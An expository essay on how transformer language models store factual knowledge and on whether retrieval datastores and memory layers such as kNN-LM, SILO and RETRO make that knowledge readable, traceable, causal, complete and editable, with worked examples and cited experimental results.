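# Retrieval databases and memory layers as a way to make a language model's knowledge inspectable

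## How language models store facts, and what it would mean to inspect them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. By training on a large body of text, the network learns many facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but no line or table inside it contains that sentence. The knowledge is stored in billions of numbers, called weights, that also encode grammar, style and everything else the network does. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* that when facts and linguistic patterns share the same weights, any particular fact is difficult to inspect, verify or update.

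Retrieval databases and memory layers are two responses to this problem. A retrieval database sits outside the network and holds text, or records that point to text, which a search step fetches while the model runs. A memory layer sits inside the network and holds a large table of learned vectors, only a few of which are used in any one prediction. Both move some knowledge out of the network's general weights and into a component with separate entries, which a person could in principle list, check, correct and delete. How much of this is possible in practice varies a lot between designs. The baseline for comparison is the ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

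### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training adjusts the network's weights, which then stay fixed. Activations are numbers that the network computes anew for every input. Each token position has a vector of activations, hundreds or thousands of numbers long, that passes through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

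Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer (most papers write "MLP"). Attention moves information between positions. Each of its several heads computes how much weight to give every earlier position and copies over a transformed version of the information there. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already at that position, so the final scores are, to a good approximation, a sum of contributions from across the network.

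### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and much of the search for stored facts has concentrated on them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the arithmetic of such a layer is almost that of a lookup table. The layer consists of two weight matrices, K and V, with a simple function f between them:

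FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Each row kᵢ of the first matrix acts as a key. The layer takes the dot product of kᵢ and the incoming vector x, then applies f, which typically sets negative results to zero. The result is the coefficient for the corresponding value vᵢ. The layer outputs the sum of the values, weighted by their coefficients.

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features. For example, one key in layer 5 responded to passages ending in "press", whether the passage was about a button or a newspaper. Keys in the upper layers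 tended to respond to topics, such as television shows.

The values were harder to interpret than the keys. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and checked whether the top token matched the word that followed the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The match rate was close to zero in the lower ten layers and rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but far too low to read the values like dictionary entries.

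Even legible memories would not have solved the problem, because the layer combines so many of them. Between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories were active on a typical input. In at least about 68% of the examples, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single memory, so someone who read every active memory would not have found the layer's answer in any one of them.

### Tracing one fact: "The capital of France is"

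Causal tracing is a way to find which activations an answer depends on. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it as an application of causal mediation analysis, and it takes three runs of the model. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the procedure goes like this:

1. In the clean run, the experimenter records every activation while the model predicts "Paris".
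2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vector for "France" at the input, and the probability of "Paris" drops.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the experimenter sets one activation, at one position and one layer, back to its clean value.

The indirect effect of that activation is how much the probability of "Paris" recovers in the third run. Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows how much the answer depends on each activation.

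Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward output at that position accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which makes a small calculated change to one feed-forward matrix so that the key for a subject retrieves a different value. Over 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

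Two other studies of the France prompt itself do not quite agree. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-2 Medium on 47 countries. In that model, feed-forward layers build up the representation at "France", and then attention heads at "is" attend back to "France" and raise the score of its capital. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a different order, in which attention heads carry "France" itself to the last position and a late feed-forward layer there turns it into "Paris", much as a function get_capital(X) would. One of those heads can also map countries to capitals on its own. They report that their account generally holds across models, including GPT-2 Medium, so model size does not obviously explain the difference.

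My reading would be idle here if the two accounts excluded each other, but they need not.

 Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found several mechanisms at work at once, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b and on a small hand-written set of facts:

- Subject heads attend to the subject and output its attributes whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still pushes "basketball".
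- Relation heads attend to the words for the relation. Given "has the capital city", they raise the scores of many cities, regardless of the country.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward layers at the last position raise the scores of many answers of the right type.

Most of these mechanisms cannot produce the answer alone, but they all add to the right answer's score, so it ends up with the highest total. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to a test for divisibility by 6 that adds 1 if a number is even, adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and always subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of 6 end above zero, even though no single component tests for divisibility by 6. The recall mechanism also works in only one direction, from subject to attribute, which may partly explain why models trained on "A is B" often fail on "B is A".

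The general outline from Meng and colleagues has held up. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as the canonical picture, with additive mechanisms as a refinement. The idea that a fact is stored in one specific place has held up less well. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. They fed all other layers activations from a different subject, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers. For about 80% of facts, a second, deeper set of layers was also enough. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". They leave open whether a model ever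 uses the second set in a normal run, but its existence is a problem for anyone who wants to delete a fact.

Some correct answers involve no stored fact. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish, and no store will contain an entry for an answer derived that way. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 examples behind the GPT-2 XL results and judged that 510 probably rested on such shortcuts. Exact recall showed the middle-layer pattern that Meng and colleagues had reported, while guesses and shortcuts depended on late feed-forward layers at the last token.

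### Superposition

We can't simply work out what each unit means and read the facts off. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts (called "features" in the literature) than their activation vectors have dimensions.

A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, which do not interfere with one another. Many more directions fit if they may overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this arrangement, called superposition, in tiny networks, one of which has to fit five features into two dimensions. The features can be drawn as five arrows spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart. When one feature is active, a readout along its own arrow gives 1, along the two neighbouring arrows about 0.31, and along the other two about −0.81. A threshold of 0.5 removes the false readings. But if an inactive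 feature's two neighbours are active together, its readout is 0.62, which passes the threshold. The scheme therefore works only for sparse features, which are rarely active and so rarely collide. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, this makes rare features natural candidates for superposition, and most individual facts come up rarely.

As a result, single neurons have mixed meanings. The same work describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. A weight attached to that neuron doesn't correspond to any one fact. The fact about Paris is stored as a pattern across many weights, each of which also helps store other facts.

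Superposition is still a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed. Neurons with mixed meanings do not by themselves prove it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions. Many researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a larger set of rarely active features. Yet Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as those features, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title. Ordinary neurons may therefore be easier to interpret than is often assumed, but interpreting a neuron is not the same as reading a fact the model has stored.

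### Three kinds of store

Here, a store is any component outside the dense weights that holds knowledge and supplies a few entries at a time. The backbone is the transformer without the store, and parametric knowledge is whatever knowledge the backbone can express on its own.

Some stores hold text that the model reads. A search step selects passages, and the network generates its answer as usual, with those passages as additional input. RETRO and Atlas work this way. Limited memory language models also look up facts in an external database, and their training keeps those facts out of the weights.

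In kNN-LM, the store holds training examples, each pairing a vector for some context in the training text with the token that came next. The entries closest to the current context add probability to their tokens, so the store affects the prediction directly and the network doesn't have to process what was retrieved. "Datastore" refers to both this kind of store and stores of text, since their entries either are text or point to it.

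Memory layers keep learned vectors inside the network. Their formula is similar to a feed-forward layer's, but it sums over only a few selected entries, or slots, out of possibly millions. A search method called product keys makes this selection practical. Engram, a related design, selects its vectors using the current short sequence of words. In both designs, training produces the entries, like any other weight, and nobody writes them by hand.

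### Five tests of inspectability

"Inspectable" can mean several things, and a store may satisfy one meaning and fail another. Five tests keep them apart.

An entry is *readable* if a person can tell what information it contains without running the model. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" meets this standard, but a vector of a thousand numbers does not. Researchers may learn what the vector does by trying many inputs, as Geva and colleagues did with their keys, but this requires running the model.

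A store is *traceable* if one can list the entries that the model used for a given output. Stores that select a few entries are traceable almost by design, because the selection step produces the list. A feed-forward layer would also yield a list, but it would have hundreds of items.

An entry is *causal* if changing it changes the output. Retrieved entries are not always causal, because a model can retrieve a passage saying that Paris is the capital of France and still answer from its weights. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in the passage and running the prompt again tests whether the answer depends on it.

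A store is *complete* for a fact if the backbone does not also hold that fact. A store-off test checks this by disabling the store and measuring what the model still knows. A design can pass the causal test and fail this one. For example, the model may answer "Lyon" when the entry reads "Lyon", but "Paris" when there is no entry. For private or dangerous information, this test matters most. If the model fails to answer one prompt, that is weak evidence that the fact is absent, given the redundant routes that Hochman and colleagues found.

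Knowledge is *editable* if one fact can be changed without disturbing others. An edit can be too narrow, so that the new answer appears only for one wording of the question, or too broad, so that it changes unrelated facts. Meng and colleagues measured both kinds of error. On their harder set of false statements, ROME kept both low, while earlier methods reduced one at the expense of the other, so ordinary weights can be edited. But each such edit takes an optimisation procedure and a set of checks, whereas a text store may need only one corrected line, or twenty if twenty passages repeat the fact.

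None of the five tests measures whether the *backbone* becomes easier to interpret. It plausibly should, because a backbone with fewer facts to hold has fewer features to pack into the same dimensions, and so less need for superposition. But training may fill the freed space with something else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that without constraints on architecture or activations, training can pack in far more features than there are neurons. The backbone also has to form queries and use what the store returns, which adds new machinery to explain. Answering the question requires measurements on the backbone itself, such as causal tracing with and without the store.

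## kNN-LM: predicting from stored training examples

The nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, adds a datastore to a trained model without changing its weights. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) started from the hypothesis that recognising that two contexts have the same next word is easier than predicting the word. Any English speaker can see that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" have the same continuations, even if they can't name a book by Dickens. If a trained model computes similar vectors for such contexts, searching stored text for a similar context can supply the next word.

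### From training text to prediction

The method has four steps:

1. Run the trained model once over a collection of text. At every position, save a key, which is the vector that the model computes for the context so far, and a value, which is the token that actually came next.
2. To predict a new token, compute the vector for the current context in the same way and find the k saved keys nearest to it.
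3. Give each neighbour the weight exp(−d), where d is its squared distance from the current vector, and divide by the total so that the weights sum to 1. The probability p_kNN of a token is the combined weight of the neighbours that have this token as their value. A token that no neighbour has gets zero.
4. Mix the result with the model's own prediction:

p(y|x) = λ·p_kNN(y|x) + (1−λ)·p_LM(y|x)

Here x is the context, y is a candidate for the next token, and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that the experimenter tunes on separate text.

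For their main experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues used a transformer with 247 million parameters and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million training tokens. The datastore therefore had 103 million entries, each with a key of 1,024 numbers. Comparing each query with every key would take too long, so they used a search library called FAISS to group the keys into 4,096 clusters and search only the 32 closest to the query. They retrieved 1,024 neighbours for each prediction, and giving the neighbours' prediction a weight of λ = 0.25 worked best.

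A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the context is "Obama was born in" and the search returns three neighbours, at distances 1, 1 and 2. The two closer ones have the value "Hawaii" and the third has "Chicago". Their weights before normalising are 0.368, 0.368 and 0.135, so p_kNN for "Hawaii" is 0.736 / 0.871 = 0.845. If the model alone gives "Hawaii" a probability of 0.30, the final figure is

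0.25 × 0.845 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.211 + 0.225 = 0.436

Of the 0.436, exactly 0.211 comes from two training passages that anyone can look up, about 0.106 from each. No other design in this group has an output that breaks down this cleanly. When a model reads retrieved passages through attention, as RETRO does, the network mixes information from the passages and the weights, so its output can't be split into a sum of their contributions.

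The breakdown doesn't show how the prediction would change if an entry were removed. One of the two "Hawaii" entries accounts for 0.106 of the final probability, but deleting it lowers that probability by only 0.028, to 0.408, because the remaining neighbours then share all the weight. In a real datastore, the next-nearest entry would also take the vacant place. Measuring an entry's effect therefore requires removing it and rerunning the prediction.

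Khandelwal and colleagues published several of these breakdowns for real predictions. In one test passage, about a singer's first operatic performance as Micaela in Bizet's "Carmen", the word to predict is "Carmen". The model alone gave it a probability of 0.167, while the neighbours gave it 0.624. More than half of that 0.624 came from a single training sentence about new operas that Mahler brought to a theatre (0.356), and another 0.069 came from a sentence about London premieres.

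### What the datastore adds

The standard measure of a language model's predictions is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric average probability the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. On the WikiText-103 test set, the datastore reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, which means the average probability of the correct token rose from about 5.4% to 6.2%. The paper's headline figure of 15.79 also relies on a separate cache of recent text from the test document.

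This gain is surprising because the datastore held only text on which the model had already trained. Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether the datastore helps simply because it memorises that text better than the weights do. They trained a second transformer until it predicted every training token perfectly, then mixed its predictions with those of the original model. This improved perplexity on the validation text by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. A transformer's weights can therefore memorise the whole corpus, but doing so brings almost none of the datastore's benefit.

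Another kNN-LM experiment is more relevant to inspection because most of the text in the datastore was never used to train the model. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, with a datastore of about 3 billion tokens, reached a perplexity of 13.73. The same architecture trained on all 3 billion tokens, without a datastore, reached 15.17. The datastore helped most with rare patterns such as names, facts and near-repeats of training sentences, which are the kind of knowledge one would want to move out of the weights.

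### Why two contexts count as near

The list of neighbours shows which passages are behind a prediction, but not why the search chose them. The search ranks passages by the distance between vectors that the backbone computes, and these vectors are as opaque as any other activations. The choice of layer from which the stored vectors, or keys, are taken makes a large difference to perplexity. Validation perplexity was 16.06 with keys from the input to the last feed-forward layer, 17.07 with keys from the model's final output, and 17.96 with no datastore.

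Sometimes the retrieved neighbours resemble the prompt in wording but not in meaning. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) asked a model for the largest supermarket chain in the UK. It correctly answered Tesco on its own, but answered Asda with the datastore because one of the nearest contexts ended in "Supermarket giant" and the next word was "Asda". An auditor could trace this error to that passage. In another example, the model misjudged the sentiment of a review until Geng and colleagues added a datastore of mathematics textbooks. The retrieved passages had nothing to do with the review but happened to express positive sentiment, and they call the improvement coincidental. An auditor would see an accurate list of the passages used, but it would explain very little about why the model got the answer right.

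*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) gives a more general reason for caution. An ordinary output layer compares the model's final vector with one learned vector per vocabulary token. A datastore works like a much bigger output layer, with roughly 5,000 vectors per token in their setup, that takes a slightly earlier vector as input. Xu and colleagues replaced the datastore with one extra learned vector per token, compared with that same earlier vector. Mixing the resulting predictions with the model's own reduced perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, while the full datastore reached about 19.1. They report that this recovered 55% of the datastore's gain.

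If a little over half of the benefit is available without retrieval, some of the probability credited to training passages has little to do with their content. The rest of the benefit is still unexplained. Adding more learned vectors per token did not close the gap, while larger datastores kept helping.

Xu and colleagues also found that approximate search gave better predictions than exact search (19.17 against 19.74), possibly because its errors prevent overfitting. Part of this difference came from the temperature, a number that divides the distances before step 3. In the "Hawaii" example, a temperature of 2 would lower p_kNN from 0.845 to 0.767 with the same three neighbours. The credit each passage receives therefore depends on a setting that engineers tune for accuracy, and the most accurate setting may not credit the sources most fairly.

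### Does better prediction mean better answers?

Lower perplexity has not led to better writing. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) gave a small GPT-2 model the first 100 tokens of 5,000 passages from WikiText-103 and had it write the next 150 tokens of each, with and without a datastore. The datastore reduced the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6 but did not consistently improve automatic measures of the generated text. Three professional editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the text written without the datastore 51% of the time. They often disagreed, so the result is best read as a tie.

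The datastore raised the probability of the correct token in only 42% of cases and lowered it in the other 58%, but perplexity still fell because the increases were large. Wang and colleagues also found that the neighbours' predictions became less certain, relative to the model's own, as the generated text got longer. They suspect that the queries become less similar to anything in the datastore because the model computes them from its own output. If so, the neighbour lists for the end of a long answer are weaker evidence than those for the beginning.

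Geng and colleagues tested kNN-LM on 22 datasets with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using one datastore of mostly Wikipedia, news and reviews and another of mathematics textbooks. The datastores often helped a little on tasks such as classifying sentiment or topic, but mostly hurt performance on tasks that require reasoning. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with the general datastore, though many of the other losses were under one percentage point. Their results better support the claim that kNN-LM does not help reasoning than their stronger claim that it does significant harm.

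Geng and colleagues then made retrieval as easy as possible by putting the test questions and their answers into the datastore. Llama 3's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 23.6% to 46.4%. The model still failed on more than half of the questions, even with the correct answer among its neighbours. A fact can therefore be in the datastore and be retrieved without determining the model's output. They did not test models above 8 billion parameters or datastores above 610 million tokens, so larger systems might do better.

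### Applying the five tests

A kNN-LM entry contains a vector and one token, so it is *readable* only if the operator also keeps the original text and a record of where each entry came from. A person can then read the whole passage.

The design is fully traceable, but at 1,024 neighbours per token, the trace for a 150-token paragraph contains 153,600 retrieved entries, counting repeats. A few neighbours may have nearly all the weight, though. In one published example, a single passage had 99.8% of it.

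Entries are *causal*, but λ limits their effect. Suppose the backbone gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is", and someone changes the value of every neighbour to "Lyon". With λ = 0.25, "Paris" still gets 0.675 and "Lyon" gets at most 0.325. At this λ, the datastore can overturn the backbone's preferred token only if that token's probability exceeds its rival's by less than one third. When the backbone strongly favours one answer, correcting the datastore may therefore change the probabilities without changing the answer.

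The datastore can be edited without any training, by adding or deleting entries. Correcting a fact takes more care, because the model computed each key from all the text before the stored word. If an editor changes a value from "Paris" to "Lyon", the keys for the words that follow still reflect "Paris". A thorough correction means fixing every passage that states the fact and running the model over each one again.

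The original design is not *complete*, because the backbone was trained on the same text that fills the datastore. The store-off test only requires setting λ to zero, which leaves an ordinary language model with all of its parametric knowledge.

### SILO: keeping text out of the weights

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) dealt with completeness in *SILO Language Models* by giving the backbone and the datastore different text. For legal reasons, they wanted to use copyrighted or private material without training on it, so that its owners could later withdraw it. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter backbone on public-domain and permissively licensed text, mostly code and legal documents. They put text with higher legal risk, such as news, books, emails and clinical notes, into datastores of up to a billion entries.

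Across eight kinds of text that were mostly unlike the training data, the backbone alone had an average perplexity of 19.0. The datastore reduced it to 12.0, close to the 11.3 of Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on high-risk text. Putting retrieved text into the model's input instead reduced perplexity only to 16.9. The comparison with Pythia somewhat favors SILO, because SILO had a datastore of matching material for each kind of test text, while Pythia had none. Results also varied widely by kind of text, with SILO far ahead of Pythia on clinical notes (6.6 against 13.1) but well behind on books (17.4 against 12.6).

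In SILO, the backbone could find useful neighbours in unfamiliar text even where it predicted that text badly. This helps to answer the worry that its opaque distances might not capture similarity in text unlike anything it has seen. Min and colleagues replaced parts of the system with Pythia to see where the remaining errors came from. Using Pythia to compute the keys helped only slightly, while using it for p_LM helped a lot.

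To test removal, they used the seven Harry Potter books. For each book in turn, they measured perplexity with the other six in the datastore and again with no Harry Potter at all:

| System | Average perplexity on the held-out book |
|---|---|
| SILO backbone, no datastore | 17.4 |
| SILO, datastore without Harry Potter | 16.5 |
| SILO, datastore with the other six books | 12.9 |
| Pythia, no datastore | 10.1 |

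Removing the books took away most of the benefit and required no retraining. This is much better evidence of completeness than the original kNN-LM could offer, but it concerns only how well the model predicts the text of a novel. The backbone may still know something about Harry Potter, because its training data included discussions from Hacker News, an online forum where people may well have mentioned the books. Min and colleagues guarantee that a deleted entry contributes to no later prediction, but the guarantee doesn't cover other copies of the same information, which is a problem for any audit of deletions. SILO also doesn't stop the model from copying protected text while it is still in the datastore.

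### Replacing the search with a trained memory

kNN-LM is slow because it searches a large datastore for every token. In *Mixture-of-Memories*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured a 7-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on its own and 9 with kNN-LM. Researchers have recently tried to keep the benefit of retrieval without the search. Lu and colleagues describe two such systems, MLP Memory and Memory Decoder, which use a small network trained to imitate a retriever's output. Both are fast, but changing a fact in either requires more training.

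Mixture-of-Memories combines a trained memory of this kind with a separate store that people can edit. It keeps the base model fixed and trains a "latent memory" of about a billion parameters to match the predictions of a kNN-LM. A second trained network works directly from the tokens, and a small router sets each component's weight at every token. With GPT-2 Large, the latent memory alone reduced perplexity on WikiText-103 from 10.45 to 9.58, and the full combination reduced it to 9.37. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the system ran at 35 tokens per second.

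The latent memory has learned from millions of retrieved neighbours but does not store them. Nobody can list the passages behind a prediction or delete one of them, which is what made kNN-LM attractive for inspection. The latent memory is therefore no more readable or traceable than an ordinary feed-forward layer.

The inspectable part of the system is a separate store, in which each entry holds a question, its answer and the source. The system searches this store once per question, and a small classifier then judges whether the retrieved answer is reliable. If the classifier accepts the answer, the system combines it with the backbone's prediction, giving the stored answer a weight of 0.8. At that weight the stored token always has the highest probability, so the model copies the stored answer. A low λ limits the influence of stored entries in kNN-LM, but here a corrected entry takes effect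 whatever the backbone would have answered.

Lu and colleagues tested this with 200 questions that each model had answered incorrectly. After they wrote the answers into an empty store, exact-match accuracy rose from 0.5% to 100% on Llama 3.1 8B and to 99.5% on Mistral 7B. They asked each question in the same words they had used to store it, so the test shows that lookup is reliable for identical wording but not whether it works when a user phrases the question differently. The test is also weak evidence about completeness, because they chose facts that the models didn't know. If the backbone did know a fact, deleting its entry would only return the model to its own answer.

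The size of the improvement also depended on how the store was connected to the model. When Lu and colleagues let the router set the explicit store's weight, the same entries improved question-answering scores by about 1 point, compared with about 8 points under the separate classifier. The router had been trained while the store was empty or nearly so, and had learned to give it little weight. The new entries changed the answer to only one of 400 unrelated control questions that the models had previously answered correctly. The release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name* went from 2017 to "May 11, 2018", which was the answer to a different question. Lu and colleagues expect such mix-ups to become more likely as the store grows, because more entries compete for each question.

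## RETRO: a model trained to read passages from a trillion-token database

kNN-LM leaves the network alone and adjusts its predictions at the very end. RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer) brings in retrieved text earlier, while the network is still computing, and trains the network to use it. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, started from the observation that a bigger model has two advantages: it does more computation, and it memorises more of its training text. They wanted to get the second advantage from a database instead.

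### From database to prediction

RETRO retrieves text for chunks of 64 tokens, not for single tokens:

1. Cut the database into chunks. Each entry holds a chunk N, its continuation F (the next 64 tokens of the same document) and a key. The key is the average of the vectors that BERT, an older transformer for encoding text, computes for N. BERT's weights stay frozen, so one pass over the database produces all the keys.
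2. Cut the input, which has 2,048 tokens, into chunks as well. Encode each one with BERT and find the entries with the nearest keys. Borgeaud and colleagues used two neighbours per chunk in training and often more in testing.
3. Pass each neighbour's 128 tokens through a small two-layer encoder, which produces one vector per token. The encoder also receives the main network's activations for the input chunk, so the same passage can produce different vectors for different inputs.
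4. Let the main network read these vectors through chunked cross-attention, an extra step in every third layer, starting at the sixth or ninth.

Cross-attention is attention to a second text. For a position with vector h and retrieved token vectors y₁, y₂ and so on, the step computes

CA(h) = Σⱼ aⱼ·(yⱼV), with aⱼ proportional to exp(yⱼKQᵀh)

where Q, K and V are learned matrices and the weights aⱼ sum to 1. The network adds the result to h. With two neighbours, the sum runs over 256 retrieved tokens.

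Storing one key per chunk saves a lot of space. Borgeaud and colleagues calculated that, for the 4 billion tokens of their Wikipedia data, kNN-LM would need 15 terabytes, while RETRO needs 215 gigabytes.

### Why a chunk reads the previous chunk's neighbours

Suppose chunks are four words long and the text is "The capital of France / is Paris, not Lyon". Once the first chunk is complete, RETRO searches with it and might find an entry whose N is "the capital of France" and F is "is Paris, a city". The network can use this entry while it predicts the second chunk.

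It can't use the second chunk's own neighbours, because finding them would require the words "is Paris, not Lyon" before the model had written them. In training the whole text is available, but searching with the second chunk would tend to return passages that contain "Paris". The network would then learn to copy answers from search results that it could never get when writing new text. For a similar reason, the search in training skips every passage from the document that the model is learning to predict.

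The reading positions are shifted back by one word. The network predicts "is" from its vector at "France", so "France" is the first position that can read the first chunk's neighbours, followed by "is", "Paris" and "not". "Lyon" reads the second chunk's neighbours because the network uses its vector there to predict the first word of the third chunk. The first three words read no neighbours.

Information from a neighbour can still reach later chunks, because ordinary attention copies it from earlier positions to later ones. A word in the tenth chunk may therefore depend on a passage that the search returned for the first chunk.

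### What a very large database added

Borgeaud and colleagues trained models with 172 million to 7.5 billion parameters. The database held 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during testing. The largest RETRO model beat both Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) on 9 of 16 kinds of text from the Pile. Both were among the largest language models of 2021, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Some of the widest margins were on computer code and old books, where long stretches of text often recur word for word.

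The table below compares the largest RETRO with an ordinary transformer of about the same size. Bits per byte measures how many bits it would take to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

| Test | Ordinary transformer | RETRO, retrieval off | RETRO, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, general web text (bits per byte) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia articles from September 2021 (bits per byte) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
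| Summaries of articles (bits per byte) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 10.65 | 10.40 | 2.22 |

The gain on C4 required an enormous database. With 4 billion tokens the score stayed at 0.78, and with 900 billion it was 0.71.

A perplexity of 2.22 means that the model gave the correct token an average probability of about 45%, up from 9%. This doesn't show that the model understood Wikipedia, because the database still contained text that overlapped with the test articles, even though Borgeaud and colleagues had removed the articles themselves. Retrieval helped far less on Wikipedia articles that people wrote or heavily edited after the database was complete.

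### The claim of interpretability

Borgeaud and colleagues presented retrieval as a partial answer to the opacity of large models, since "one can directly visualise or modify the neighbours that are being used". Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) had already proposed retrieval in *REALM* as a way to capture knowledge "in a more modular and interpretable way".

REALM learns to fill in missing words with the help of documents from a source such as Wikipedia, and it trains the search along with the rest of the model. Its prediction is a sum over documents:

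p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|z,x)·p(z|x)

Here x is the input, y is the missing text and z is a document. As with kNN-LM, one can list the documents and calculate how much of the final probability came through each. But the term p(y|z,x) depends on both the document and the model's weights. If the weights encode that the British currency is the pound, the model can give "pound" a high probability whatever document is retrieved, and the sum will still attribute that probability to the document. Guu and colleagues added an empty document to the candidates for predictions that need no retrieval, but nothing forces those predictions to go through it.

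In both REALM and RETRO, the list of passages records what the network could read. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the network used those passages, so the phrase "the neighbours that are being used" is too strong.

### How much of the gain is copying?

A model with access to its training data might do well on a test by finding the test text there. To measure this effect, Borgeaud and colleagues retrieved the ten nearest training passages for each test chunk and found the longest run of tokens it shared with any of them. They then recalculated the scores using only chunks with less than a given overlap. RETRO benefited more from overlap than the ordinary transformer did, but it still scored better on chunks whose longest shared run was at most 8 of their 64 tokens. The researchers concluded that copying explained only a modest part of the gain.

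Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) objected in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* that an overlap of eight tokens is not small. A chunk can pass the filter as new text even when its whole gain comes from the few words it shares with a neighbour. To look at single tokens instead, they rebuilt a RETRO of about 425 million parameters with 52 billion tokens of text and sorted the test tokens by how many consecutive words, ending with the token itself, also appeared in a retrieved passage.

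Retrieval reduced the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by 11% overall, with reductions ranging from 3% on Wikipedia to 42% on computer code. On net, it slightly worsened predictions of tokens that appeared in no retrieved passage. Loss on tokens that ended a five-word match with a retrieved passage was 6% of the loss on tokens without a match. Norlund and colleagues concluded that the gain came "almost exclusively" from copying.

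I would put it less strongly if the study were the only one, because a match of one token counts as overlap. 

If a model found "Paris" in a differently worded passage and used it correctly, that prediction would also be counted in the overlap group. The rebuilt model was also small, with about 2.5% of the original's data. Norlund and colleagues suspect that larger versions improve mostly on tokens without a match.

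However, a second experiment supports the same conclusion. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measured how well two kinds of similarity predicted the benefit of retrieval for each chunk. The number of shared tokens had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the benefit, against 0.33 for the distance between embeddings. They then replaced the search at test time with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Perplexity (lower is better) was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with embedding search and 8.95 with BM25, even though the network had never trained with BM25 neighbours.

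In an ablation by Borgeaud and colleagues, RETRO kept 22% of the benefit of retrieval when it could read only the matching chunks (N), and 56% when it could read only their continuations (F). Much of the benefit therefore comes from seeing how a similar text continued.

### What copying means for an auditor

Copying makes RETRO's output easier to audit, because anyone can compare it with the retrieved passages and mark the words that match. Borgeaud and colleagues did this for several samples. Given the opening lines of *Hamlet*, RETRO continued the play correctly from two retrieved copies. With retrieval off, it invented dialogue in the right style and eventually repeated one line. In that example, at least, deleting the copies from the database would stop the model from reciting the scene.

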